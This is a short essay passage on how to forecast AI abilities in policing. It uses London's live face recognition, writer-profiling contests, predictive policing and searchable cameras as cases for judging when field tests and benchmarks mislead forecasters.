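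In early 2019, a forecaster looking at live face recognition in London would have seen improving laboratory results but poor results from an independent field test. Trusting the field test would have led them to predict continued failure, but false alerts became rare within six years. A field test measures one version of the software in one place, so a forecaster has to ask whether the next version will have the same fault.

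The questions also fail when an ability comes from outside the field. In 2018, someone forecasting how well software could profile a writer would have found ground truth and regular contests, but would still have missed general language models, which nobody had entered in those contests.

Forecasts that are still open, such as the AI100 panel's about public safety in 2030, would be a fairer test of these questions. The answers for predictive policing are discouraging, since police records are an incomplete measure of crime and the Plainfield test went badly. For cameras that officers can search by typing a description, it is easy to check whether a result is correct, but there seem to be no public error trends or independent field tests, so the answers lead to a forecast of no change. That forecast will have been wrong if many cities come to depend on searchable cameras by 2030.
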